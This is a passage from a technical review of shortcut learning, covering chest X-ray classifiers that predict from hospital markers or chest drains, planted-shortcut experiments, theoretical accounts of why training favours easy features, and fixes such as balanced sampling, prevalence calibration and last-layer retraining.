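Scientists rarely treat every mechanism that fits the data as equally plausible. *From Observation to Insight* describes the search for equations in data as a case where many candidates fit and a preference for simple ones determines which one is chosen. According to the paper, discovery requires such a preference, though most successes so far are rediscoveries of known physical laws.

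McCormick accepts that simplicity is often a good guide but says that it is itself an identifying assumption, and that researchers should state it along with the alternatives it rules out. In the pooled pea data, simplicity might well favour the wrong mechanism, because two weighted coin flips are arguably simpler than pairs of hidden factors that pass from parent to offspring. Restricting the class of models isn't always enough either. In the epidemic example, the equations were exactly right, but the early data still didn't determine the size of the peak.

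The reply is stronger for laws that can be written as a short formula. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) generated data from known formulas, added noise, and searched for the formula with the shortest description length, a measure that penalizes both complexity and poor fit. When the noise was low, the search recovered the true formula. The search also predicted better than neural networks, which were limited by how well they could fill the gaps between data points.

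When the noise was high, the search instead returned something trivial, such as a constant. One can estimate where this happens by comparing the two description lengths. Let $N$ be the number of data points, $s$ the standard deviation of the noise, $\delta$ the standard deviation of the true formula's output, and $k$ its number of parameters. $\Delta$ is the extra penalty for the formula's structure. The true formula beats a constant, on average, if

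$$\frac{N}{2}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\delta^2}{s^2}\right) > \Delta + \frac{k-1}{2}\ln N$$

The left side is the formula's gain from fitting better, and the right side is the penalty for its complexity. If $k = 3$ and $\Delta = 10$, the formula scores worse than a constant once the noise exceeds about 1.7 times $\delta$ with 100 data points, or about 16 times $\delta$ with 10,000. These are upper limits, since some other formula may score better than the true one at lower noise.

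A model's accuracy does not reveal that it has missed the law. At the limit for 10,000 data points, predicting a constant value gives a typical error only 0.2% above the lowest possible. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found that predictions were close to optimal both when the search recovered the true formula and when noise made this impossible, and were noticeably worse only in between. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025) reports that varied formulas appear near this transition and describe the same data in conflicting ways.

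More data always helps here, because the saving grows in proportion to $N$ while the penalty grows only with $\log N$. With enough data, the true formula scores best at any finite noise level. *Integral Bayesian symbolic regression for optimal discovery of governing equations* (2025) reports recovering the true equations of well-known model systems from only tens of noisy points.

But this works only if the search can consider the true formula and the observations distinguish it from the others. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) tested both conditions with Lorenz-84, a three-equation model of atmospheric circulation. When the search could not use any of the true terms, one method still found equations with a held-out R-squared of 1.00 on two of five repeating trajectories. When the system had settled at a fixed point, even a search restricted to the true terms recovered the equations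 poorly, because those terms can also form other equations that fit equally well. Longer recordings did not solve this, because a system at rest keeps producing the same observation.

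## Chest X-rays: classifiers that predict from the hospital instead of the disease

Even when a dataset contains everything a model needs to recognise a disease, the model can learn to rely on another feature that predicts the diagnosis just as well or better. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many failures of this kind under the name shortcut learning.

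Their simplest case is a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than guessing when position no longer indicated the class, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) each separated the two classes in the training data, so a network could use any of them to classify those images correctly.

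Shortcut learning is when a model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the target in the training data but not after the shift in question. Shape is a core feature here because its relation to the target is part of the mechanism of interest and still holds after the shift. Position is a shortcut only because someone moved the shapes, and a network used only on the original layout could have kept predicting accurately from position.

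### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and they kept 3,807 from Indiana University's hospital network as an outside test. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had these scores on patients it had not seen:

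| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the two hospitals together than on either one because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. AUC depends on how a model ranks pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. In the pooled data, nearly three quarters of these pairs consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH, so a model can rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

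They then trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps of the regions that influenced it most highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, because when they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

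The network's score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana because recognising the hospital could no longer raise it. The drop doesn't mean that the network read lungs worse there, since 0.815 is slightly higher than its score within either training hospital.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the shortcut did harm. Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and the NIH and 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each hospital. When both hospitals had a 5% pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. All four unbalanced training sets raised the AUC at the training hospitals and lowered it in Indiana. But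 Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each AUC there is uncertain by nearly 0.1 in either direction.

The original gap between 34.2% and 1.2% came partly from the patients and partly from the labelling. Many patients at Mount Sinai were too ill to travel to the radiology department. The researchers' software also labelled an image as pneumonia whenever the radiologist's report mentioned it as a possibility, so a network that used the hospital to predict the label was partly predicting how the software labelled reports.

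### COVID-19 images from two sources

Early in the pandemic, many developers took their COVID-19 X-rays from one collection and their other X-rays from another, so any difference between the collections coincided perfectly with the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this setup in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their positive images were 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and their negative images came from the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues used.

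The resulting networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region and research team.

To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues computed saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the left and right markers, the edges of the picture or the shoulders. The researchers then edited the images to test whether these features affected the predictions. When they swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive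 one. Almost none of the 1,000 random patches they swapped for comparison had such a large effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to be in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

The researchers also tested other explanations for the poor results on outside data. Simpler models showed the same gap, and the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

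They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease, but this estimate is looser than the rest of the study. Half of the performance remained when the networks were tested at new hospitals, and they argued that part of this half also came from shortcuts that networks can recognise at any hospital, such as the patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam. They showed that such shortcuts were available, but did not measure how much their classifiers gained from them.

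### When the marker predicts better than the disease

Even a perfect learner could predict from the hospital instead of the disease, so the training is not necessarily to blame in these cases. Suppose that half of the patients in a set of records are ill. A shadow on the lung agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of cases (it is present in 80% of ill patients and absent in 80% of healthy ones). A hospital marker agrees with the diagnosis in 95% of cases. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the marker and the shadow are independent.

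By Bayes' theorem, the shadow multiplies the odds of disease by 0.8/0.2 = 4 if it is present and divides them by 4 if it is absent. The marker does the same with 0.95/0.05 = 19. The probabilities are therefore:

| Shadow | Marker | Odds of disease | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 76 to 1 | 98.7% |
| Absent | Present | 19 to 4 | 82.6% |
| Present | Absent | 4 to 19 | 17.4% |
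| Absent | Absent | 1 to 76 | 1.3% |

The more probable answer always agrees with the marker, whether or not the shadow is present. So the most accurate yes-or-no classifier uses only the marker, and it is right 95% of the time.

At a hospital where the marker is equally common among ill and healthy patients, this classifier would be right 50% of the time, while one that relied on the shadow would be right 80% of the time.

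A classifier trained with cross-entropy lowers its loss by learning the whole table, and if it does, its probabilities keep some information about the shadow. At the new hospital, its yes-or-no answers are still right only half the time, but its probabilities rank patients with an AUC of 0.65, compared with the 0.80 that the shadow alone would give.

The argument from accuracy holds here. The yes-or-no classifier reaches the lowest possible error, so it has learned something true about the data-generating process, namely how ill and healthy patients came to be in the records. This doesn't help anyone who wants to detect the disease, because the classifier would work equally well if the disease left no trace in the lungs.

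More records from the same hospitals would only measure the 95% more precisely. The shortcut is part of the optimal predictor, so a learner that came closer to the optimum would depend on it more reliably. Geirhos and colleagues likewise observe that shortcuts don't disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude, because the larger dataset usually has systematic biases too. (The stars and moons were a different case. Shape alone would have been sufficient there, and the network preferred position anyway.)

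A formal definition from outside medicine makes the link with the optimal predictor explicit. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, divide the input into a core part $z_c$ and a spurious part $z_s$ such that

$$z_s \not\perp y \mid z_c \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_s \perp y \mid z_c \ \text{ in deployment}$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". The first condition means that $z_s$ adds information about the target $y$ even to someone who already knows $z_c$, so any model that gets all the training probabilities right has to use it.

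Their own model predicted which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given problem. Its R-squared was 0.85 on ordinary test problems but fell to 0.23 when they stretched the problems' numerical values in a way that affects neither algorithm. A model restricted to inputs that the stretching leaves unchanged scored 0.45 both times. Similarly, in the hospital example, the shortcut predicts better than the stable feature at the original hospital but worse elsewhere.

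### Whether current medical models still do this

Much of the recent evidence concerns pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A drain therefore predicts the diagnosis well in hospital records, but patients who still need a diagnosis don't yet have a drain.

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained on medical images paired with text. Five detected pneumothorax better when a drain was visible. The sixth did not, but this offers little reassurance because it detected pneumothorax no better than chance in their other tests. The improvement in the five suggests that they relied on the drain but does not prove it, since lungs that need a drain may also be more visibly collapsed.

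The gap in AUC between images with and without drains also varies a lot. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal et al., 2026) cites an older network that scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on those without. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of MedCLIP, one of the six models, it scored 0.840 and 0.812. Even this small difference is hard to interpret, because software produced the drain labels for healthy patients. The researchers checked five images themselves and found that the software had missed a drain in three.

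In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a standard network on images chosen so that 75% of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of the others. The network had an AUC of 0.995 on test images in which only the patients with pneumothorax had drains. When only the patients without pneumothorax had drains, its AUC fell to 0.23, far worse than chance. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in ordinary practice, because they kept only images that another network had confidently classified as showing a drain or not.

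They also tried two foundation models, large networks that developers pretrain on broad data so that others can adapt them. These did better overall, but a pneumothorax classifier the researchers trained from one of them was still overconfident about patients with drains and underconfident about the rest. The researchers see no reason to expect foundation models to avoid this problem. If the drain can be detected in the image and is correlated with the label, a classifier built on a foundation model will predict the label better by using it.

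A model can also use one disease as a shortcut for predicting another, since very ill patients often have several. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a single disease to normal X-rays, then tested four existing models, including two foundation models, on the edited images. Adding a lung mass, for example, raised the foundation model Ark+'s predictions for every other condition tested. Some of that rise may be justified, because radiologists who checked the edited images found an enlarged heart in 92% of those meant to show fluid in the lungs, and in 35% to 50% of those meant to show each of the other conditions.

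Models that answer questions about X-rays in words can also use the question itself as a shortcut. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions. A medical language model that was not given the X-rays answered 55.3% correctly, more than two of the five systems that received both image and question. One of those two answered yes to every question. The best of the five scored 68.8%. On the part of the test where the condition asked about was always present, the model without images scored 91.8%. On a separate balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

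Other kinds of medical images also often reveal which hospital they came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten foundation models for microscope images of tissue. The hospital was easier to predict from the models' activations than the type of cancer was. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the hospital could be predicted with 93% to 99% accuracy for nine of the ten models.

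Such numbers don't prove that a diagnosis depends on the hospital. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the hospital where a brain scan was taken can be identified even from the activations of networks with no pretraining, so the activations may simply preserve a signature already in the image. The pathology study has stronger evidence. Classifiers built on these models tended to confuse a cancer with other types from the same hospital, a pattern that random errors would not produce.

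### What a passed external test excludes

The usual safeguard is external validation, testing a model on data from hospitals that contributed nothing to its training. Some models pass, including the COVID-19 classifier described in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022). Its AUC was 0.82 on later patients from its own hospital system and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets, so little of its score can depend on features found only at the home hospitals, such as their style of marker.

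The choice of data may have helped. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether networks that respond only to an image's sharpness or contrast could distinguish positive from negative X-rays in several COVID-19 datasets. The networks could do so in COVIDx, an early public collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. Those three have the same names as the outside datasets in the 2022 study.

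An external test can't rule out a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. If the marker in the earlier example agreed with the diagnosis in 90% of cases there, the classifier that follows it would be right 90% of the time and beat the one that follows the shadow. Zech and colleagues point out that drains accompany treated pneumothorax wherever doctors use them, so a network that looks for drains may do well at many hospitals and then miss the condition in untreated patients in an emergency department. They suspect that portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move, provide a similar shortcut.

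Passing an external test doesn't show what the model uses to make its predictions. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, a COVID-19 study from 2026, acknowledges that it can't rule out shortcuts, because the researchers did not test the model on images with the markers, the borders or everything outside the lungs hidden.

A failed test at a new hospital is ambiguous too, because the hospital may have milder cases or stricter labels. Either can lower the score of a model that relies on signs of disease in the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues had to rule out such explanations separately before they could attribute the failure to shortcuts.

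A model can also learn shortcuts when it is trained and used at a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department to help predict the disease. The researchers learned only afterwards that the emergency department's scanners came from a different manufacturer and that its images had inverted colours.

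### Balancing, hiding and correcting for the marker

Balanced sampling prevents a classifier from learning to use the marker. In the example, the marker disagrees with the diagnosis in 500 of 10,000 records. If the training set consists of these 500 and 500 of the others, with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients in each group, the marker carries no information about the diagnosis. The best classifier for these 1,000 records uses the shadow, and it is right 80% of the time at any hospital where the shadow has the same relation to the disease. The balanced training set of Zech and colleagues worked this way, and their classifier scored nearly the same at the hospitals it was trained on as it did elsewhere.

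Balancing the data in this example means discarding nine tenths of it, although giving the rare records more weight would avoid this. Balancing also requires that someone recorded the marker. Balancing the data across the two hospitals would not have balanced it across the departments within them. Balancing was impossible for the first COVID-19 dataset because all the negative images came from the NIH and all the positive ones came from the other source.

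Hiding or altering part of an image is the most direct way to find out whether a model uses it. Sourget and colleagues cite earlier work in which chest X-ray classifiers performed well with the lungs covered up, so the classifiers could almost certainly use something else. Hiding is less promising as a fix because it deals with one feature at a time, and there can be many. Each of the 36 regions was enough to identify an X-ray as coming from the NIH.

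Researchers can try to deal with all of them at once by removing information about the hospital from a model's activations. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) subtracted each hospital's average from the features of stomach tissue slides. This reduced a simple classifier's accuracy at identifying the hospital from 91% to 71%, compared with 52% for always naming the most common hospital. A more thorough correction brought it below 60% but did not improve the diagnosis any further. The hospital information left by the first correction was apparently harmless, which is another reason not to assume that a model uses the hospital as a shortcut just because its activations reveal it. However, corrections don't always suffice. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* describes a comparison of 20 pathology models in which performance still dropped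 between hospitals after both standardising the stains and correcting the activations.

Edited images can also go into the training data. Cooke and colleagues trained a network on real X-rays and on copies with an added disease, and its AUC on outside data improved for five of six conditions. But every edited copy had only one added disease, so the network learned a new, milder shortcut and underestimated other conditions when it detected one disease.

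Kina and Petersen leave the network alone and correct its output. Let $\pi_g$ be the share of ill patients among the training cases in group $g$ (with or without a drain), and let $\pi^*$ be a reference share that is the same for both groups. The correction is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}$$

In the example with the shadow, 95% of patients with the marker are ill, as are 5% of those without it. With $\pi^*$ at 50%, the correction divides the odds by 19 in the first group and multiplies them by 19 in the second. Only the factor of 4 from the shadow remains, so the classifier is right 80% of the time at the new hospital. The correction works only for a model that learned the probabilities, because the yes-or-no classifier's output doesn't depend on the shadow.

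Kina and Petersen fitted a version of this correction to validation data and applied it to the real X-rays. It raised the network's AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 on the images where only healthy patients had drains, and lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 on those where only ill patients did. The correction uses only the network's output and the presence of a drain, so the network must have learned other information about the disease, even though its uncorrected predictions made it look as if it had learned only to find drains. Some of that information could come from other shortcuts, which the correction does not remove. To use the correction, a hospital also needs to know whether each new patient has a drain.

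## Planted shortcuts: why training can prefer an easier feature to a better one

In the hospital example, the marker predicted the diagnosis better than the shadow on the lung, so even a perfect learner would have used it. But networks also adopt shortcuts that the optimal predictor ignores. Suppose the shadow agreed with the diagnosis in every case and the marker in only 95% of cases. The marker then adds nothing for anyone who can see the shadow:

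$$P(Y \mid \text{shadow}, \text{marker}) = P(Y \mid \text{shadow})$$

A network that follows the marker anyway has failed to learn the true mapping because of how it was trained, not because of the data. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats this as a standard case in research on shortcuts, where the core feature predicts perfectly but is harder to learn. Researchers study it by planting a shortcut in artificial data, which lets them control separately how well the shortcut predicts and how easily a network can learn it.

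### Simplicity and availability

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment of this kind. Each example consisted of 50 numbers. The first was normally positive for one class and negative for the other, but in 10% of examples it fell in a narrow band around zero whatever the class, so a classifier that used only this number could be right at most 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 numbers predicted the class perfectly, but its values fell in seven separate intervals that alternated between the two classes, so a classifier needed six boundaries instead of one.

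The networks were right on 94% to 95% of test examples. When the researchers scrambled the first number across examples, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks had learned nothing usable from the other 49. The same networks reached 100% when the first number was missing from the data, so they were capable of learning from the others. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings didn't help. Accuracy on the training data was 98% or higher, which suggests the networks memorised many of the ambiguous examples instead of using the better features.

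Shah and colleagues call this preference simplicity bias, and measure simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, gave a more general definition and proved that the bias exists in networks with one hidden layer. In the experiment, the bias lowered the networks' ordinary test accuracy by 5 percentage points, but someone who didn't know the lowest achievable error could easily have taken 95% for the best possible score.

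Simplicity is only one reason why a feature may be easy to learn. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right class, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated a core feature $z_c$ and a shortcut $z_s$ and combined them into an input of 100 numbers:

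$$x = \alpha_c w_c z_c + \alpha_s w_s z_s$$

Here $w_c$ and $w_s$ are random directions, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_s$ set how large each feature is in the input. Multiplying a feature by 64 adds no information, so it makes no difference to an optimal classifier. But it strongly affects gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. If a feature is $\alpha$ times larger, the adjustments to its weight are $\alpha$ times larger, and a weight change of any given size has $\alpha$ times the effect on the output. So the feature's influence on the output grows $\alpha^2$ times as fast at first.

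The core feature in these experiments was right 90% of the time, so an optimal classifier would also make some use of a correlated shortcut. Hermann and colleagues measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the optimal classifier did. Networks relied on it too much when it was right only 85% of the time but was 64 times larger than the core feature, and this bias increased with depth. Networks without nonlinear units showed little bias even though they also learn larger features faster, so faster learning alone does not explain a lasting preference.

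Their theory predicts that a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero when their input is negative) is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger $\alpha\mu$, where $\mu$ is the distance of the feature's average from zero in each class, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu = 1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu = 1.04$, so the network should be more sensitive to the less accurate feature once its $\alpha$ is more than 1.24 times that of the other. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative, so the theory is a better guide to the direction of the bias than to its size.

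Image networks can also favour an easier feature over a more reliable one. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the class. When the circle was much larger, a standard image network was biased towards it, even if its colour was the less reliable guide. Shrinking the background in photographs of birds, or removing its colour, helped networks recognise birds in unusual surroundings.

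### A proof for the XOR problem

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, worked out mathematically how training arrives at a shortcut in one simple task. Each of the $d$ inputs is +1 or −1. The label $y$ is the XOR ("exclusive or") of the first two, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same, so $y = -x_1x_2$. The third input, $x_3$, is the shortcut, and it equals the label in all but a share $\lambda$ of examples. The remaining $d - 3$ inputs are coin flips.

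| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Label | Usual $x_3$ | $x_3$ in exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ predicts the label on its own, because both labels are equally common for each value of either feature. Together they always determine the label, while $x_3$ is wrong in a fraction $\lambda$ of cases. If $\lambda > 0$, the optimal classifier uses $x_1$ and $x_2$ and ignores $x_3$.

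The network has $p$ hidden units and computes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x)$$

and the sign of $f(x)$ is its prediction. Such a network can solve the task with four units, because $\tfrac12\big(|x_1 - x_2| - |x_1 + x_2|\big)$ equals the label and each absolute value takes two units. LaBonte and Muthukumar trained it by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each adjustment from a random batch of examples. Every batch was new, so memorisation played no part. They proved that training passes through three phases:

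1. **Alignment.** All weights start small and random. A unit with a positive $a_j$ raises the output whenever it is active. It lowers the loss if it is active mainly when $x_3$ is +1, so training pushes its weight on $x_3$ upwards. In units with a negative $a_j$, training pushes this weight downwards. Very soon, the weight on $x_3$ has the same sign as $a_j$ in every unit.
2. **Growth of the shortcut.** Each step now increases the weight on $x_3$ roughly in proportion to its size, so it grows exponentially. The weights for XOR can also grow in this way, but the initial push they get is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. This is because $x_3$ is useful by itself, while a unit can learn about XOR only from examples where $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine whether it is active. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction equals $x_3$ for almost every input.
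3. **Suppression of the core feature.** This phase takes up most of the training. The network is now confidently right about the usual examples, so they produce almost no further adjustments, and the exceptions are too rare to make up for this. The weight on $x_3$ is also so large that $x_3$ nearly always determines whether a unit is active. As long as $x_1$ and $x_2$ can't switch the unit on or off, it responds to them linearly, and no linear function of them helps to predict XOR.

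The theorem requires $\lambda$ to shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as the number of inputs $d$ grows. Accuracy then tends to 100% on the usual examples and 0% on the exceptions, even after as much training as the network would need to learn XOR if $x_3$ were uninformative. Overall accuracy is close to $1 - \lambda$, which is nearly perfect, so an ordinary test would hardly reveal the failure.

Only the third phase requires the exceptions to be so rare. In that phase, the weight on $x_3$ changes at each step by approximately

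$$\Delta w \approx \eta\, w\,\big(1 - \lambda - \psi(\gamma)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network favours the answer that $x_3$ suggests, and $\psi(\gamma) = 1/(1 + e^{-\gamma})$ is the probability it gives to that answer. The weight stops growing when this probability reaches $1 - \lambda$. With 10% exceptions, that happens at 90%, which is the correct confidence for a model that knows only $x_3$. The exceptions still cause a substantial loss at that point, and the network can reduce it by learning XOR.

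LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed this case only in a simplified model with one unit. In that model, the weight for XOR grows exponentially at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$ and eventually overtakes the weight on $x_3$. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, overtaking takes about 5 times as long with 1% exceptions as with 10%, and about 32 times as long with 0.1%. In simulations of whole networks trained on data with enough exceptions, several units began to learn XOR around step 500, while others continued to follow $x_3$. Relying on the shortcut can therefore be temporary, but it may last until training ends.

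The way a network is trained can also affect how much it relies on a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on pictures of coloured digits in which the colour was the shortcut. The networks learned the colour before the digit. Smaller batches, which make the changes to the network during training more random, reduced the bias towards colour, while noise in the pictures increased it. Their theory also predicts that small batches favour the core feature, but it assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each feature. Smaller batches are unlikely to be a general remedy, since Shah and colleagues varied the batch size and did not remove the bias.

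### The kernel account

Another theory describes training using the neural tangent kernel, a function of two inputs that measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output for the other. Its value may be high for two photographs with similar backgrounds, for instance, so learning the label of one also shifts the prediction for the other.

In an infinitely wide network, the kernel stays the same during training. We can then divide what the network has to learn into separate patterns across the data, called eigenfunctions. Each pattern's eigenvalue $\mu_i$ sets how fast the network learns it. With squared error, the share of the pattern left to learn after time $t$ is $e^{-\eta\mu_i t}$. If the first pattern's eigenvalue is ten times the second's, the network will have learned only 37% of the second pattern when it has learned 99% of the first.

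Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, proved that shortcuts can have the largest eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) for linear networks trained on data that form bell-shaped clusters. If the cluster centres are about equally far from zero, the largest eigenvalues belong to the patterns that pick out the largest clusters. When most of the training examples contain the shortcut, the largest clusters are the shortcut's, so the network learns the shortcut first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also uses the NTK to prove that networks learn a shortcut faster early in training if the shortcut is sufficiently simpler than the core feature.

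Lim and colleagues also found that large clusters keep more influence after training has finished. If the centres are at distance 1 from zero and at right angles to one another, a cluster that contains a share $\pi$ of the data gets a weight of

$$\frac{\pi}{\sigma^2 + \pi}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. With a variance of 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets 5.2 times the weight of one with 5%. With a variance of 0.01, it gets only 1.2 times the weight. But this formula describes the best possible linear function, so the lasting influence is partly a limitation of linear models rather than a failure of training.

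Other researchers had blamed shortcuts on training's tendency to maximise the margin, roughly the distance between the examples and the decision boundary. Lim and colleagues showed that a strong penalty on large outputs, which counteracts this tendency, gives the same decision boundary as training with squared error. The shortcut can dominate that boundary too, so maximising the margin can't be the only cause.

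The researchers also tested a standard image network on photographs of birds and celebrities. The shortcut labels matched the leading eigenfunctions better than the true labels did, but the researchers chose those shortcut labels based on the network's predictions, which weakens this evidence. They acknowledge that their proofs cover only linear networks and clustered data, that their result about learning speed assumes infinite width, and that their measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present. A large eigenvalue also doesn't always mean a large final influence, because moving a cluster's centre further from zero raises its eigenvalue but can lower its final weight.

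### Where the shortcut sits in a network

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, asked which layers are responsible. They planted three shortcuts: a faint digit in the corner of a picture, the background behind a bird, and a link between gender and hair colour in portraits. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on data with the shortcut and the others on clean data, in which the shortcut predicted nothing. They then measured errors on clean test data, with two questions in mind:

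- **Encoding.** If the early blocks learn from clean data and the later blocks from data with the shortcut, how much of the damage disappears? This shows how far the early blocks make the shortcut easy for later ones to use.
- **Forgetting.** If the early blocks learn from data with the shortcut and the later blocks from clean data, how much of the damage remains? This shows how far the early blocks have lost the core feature.

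They concluded that shallow layers mostly encode the shortcut, that deeper layers mostly forget the core feature, and that no single block explains the whole effect. The claim about shallow layers is a simplification. In one network, two early blocks accounted for 80% of the encoding of the corner digit, but for the portraits the second-to-last block contributed the most in all four networks, at 59% to 65%.

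The result for forgetting is more consistent. When the shortcut was common, the last layer alone accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting. For example, a ResNet-18 network had an error rate of 4.3% after training on clean pictures and 25.3% after training with a prominent corner digit. With only the last layer trained on clean pictures, the error rate would be about 9%. The earlier layers had therefore lost fairly little information, and most of the extra errors came from how the last layer used it.

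### Retraining the last layer

This suggests a simple repair, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson had already tested in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained a network in the usual way, then replaced its last layer with one fitted on a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label.

Their main example was Waterbirds, a set of edited photographs in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear against the matching background, water or land. The researchers measured accuracy for each of the four combinations of bird and background and reported the lowest. Retraining the last layer raised the lowest accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when a network stops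 using a feature that usually helps.

The core feature was still available when every training picture had a matching background. A network trained only on such pictures had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%, which rose to 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. However, this network had already been trained on ImageNet, so it may have been able to recognise birds before it saw any of these pictures.

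Networks trained from scratch provide a better test. Kirichenko and colleagues used pictures whose top half showed the shortcut, a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half showed the core feature, which was one of two other digits, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the dataset. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the top half and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. But a new last layer fitted on balanced data could identify the bottom digits and the clothes accurately.

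Shah and colleagues had used the same pictures of digits with cars and trucks, and found that changing the vehicle did not affect the networks' predictions. The two results are compatible because a network can represent a feature that its last layer does not use.
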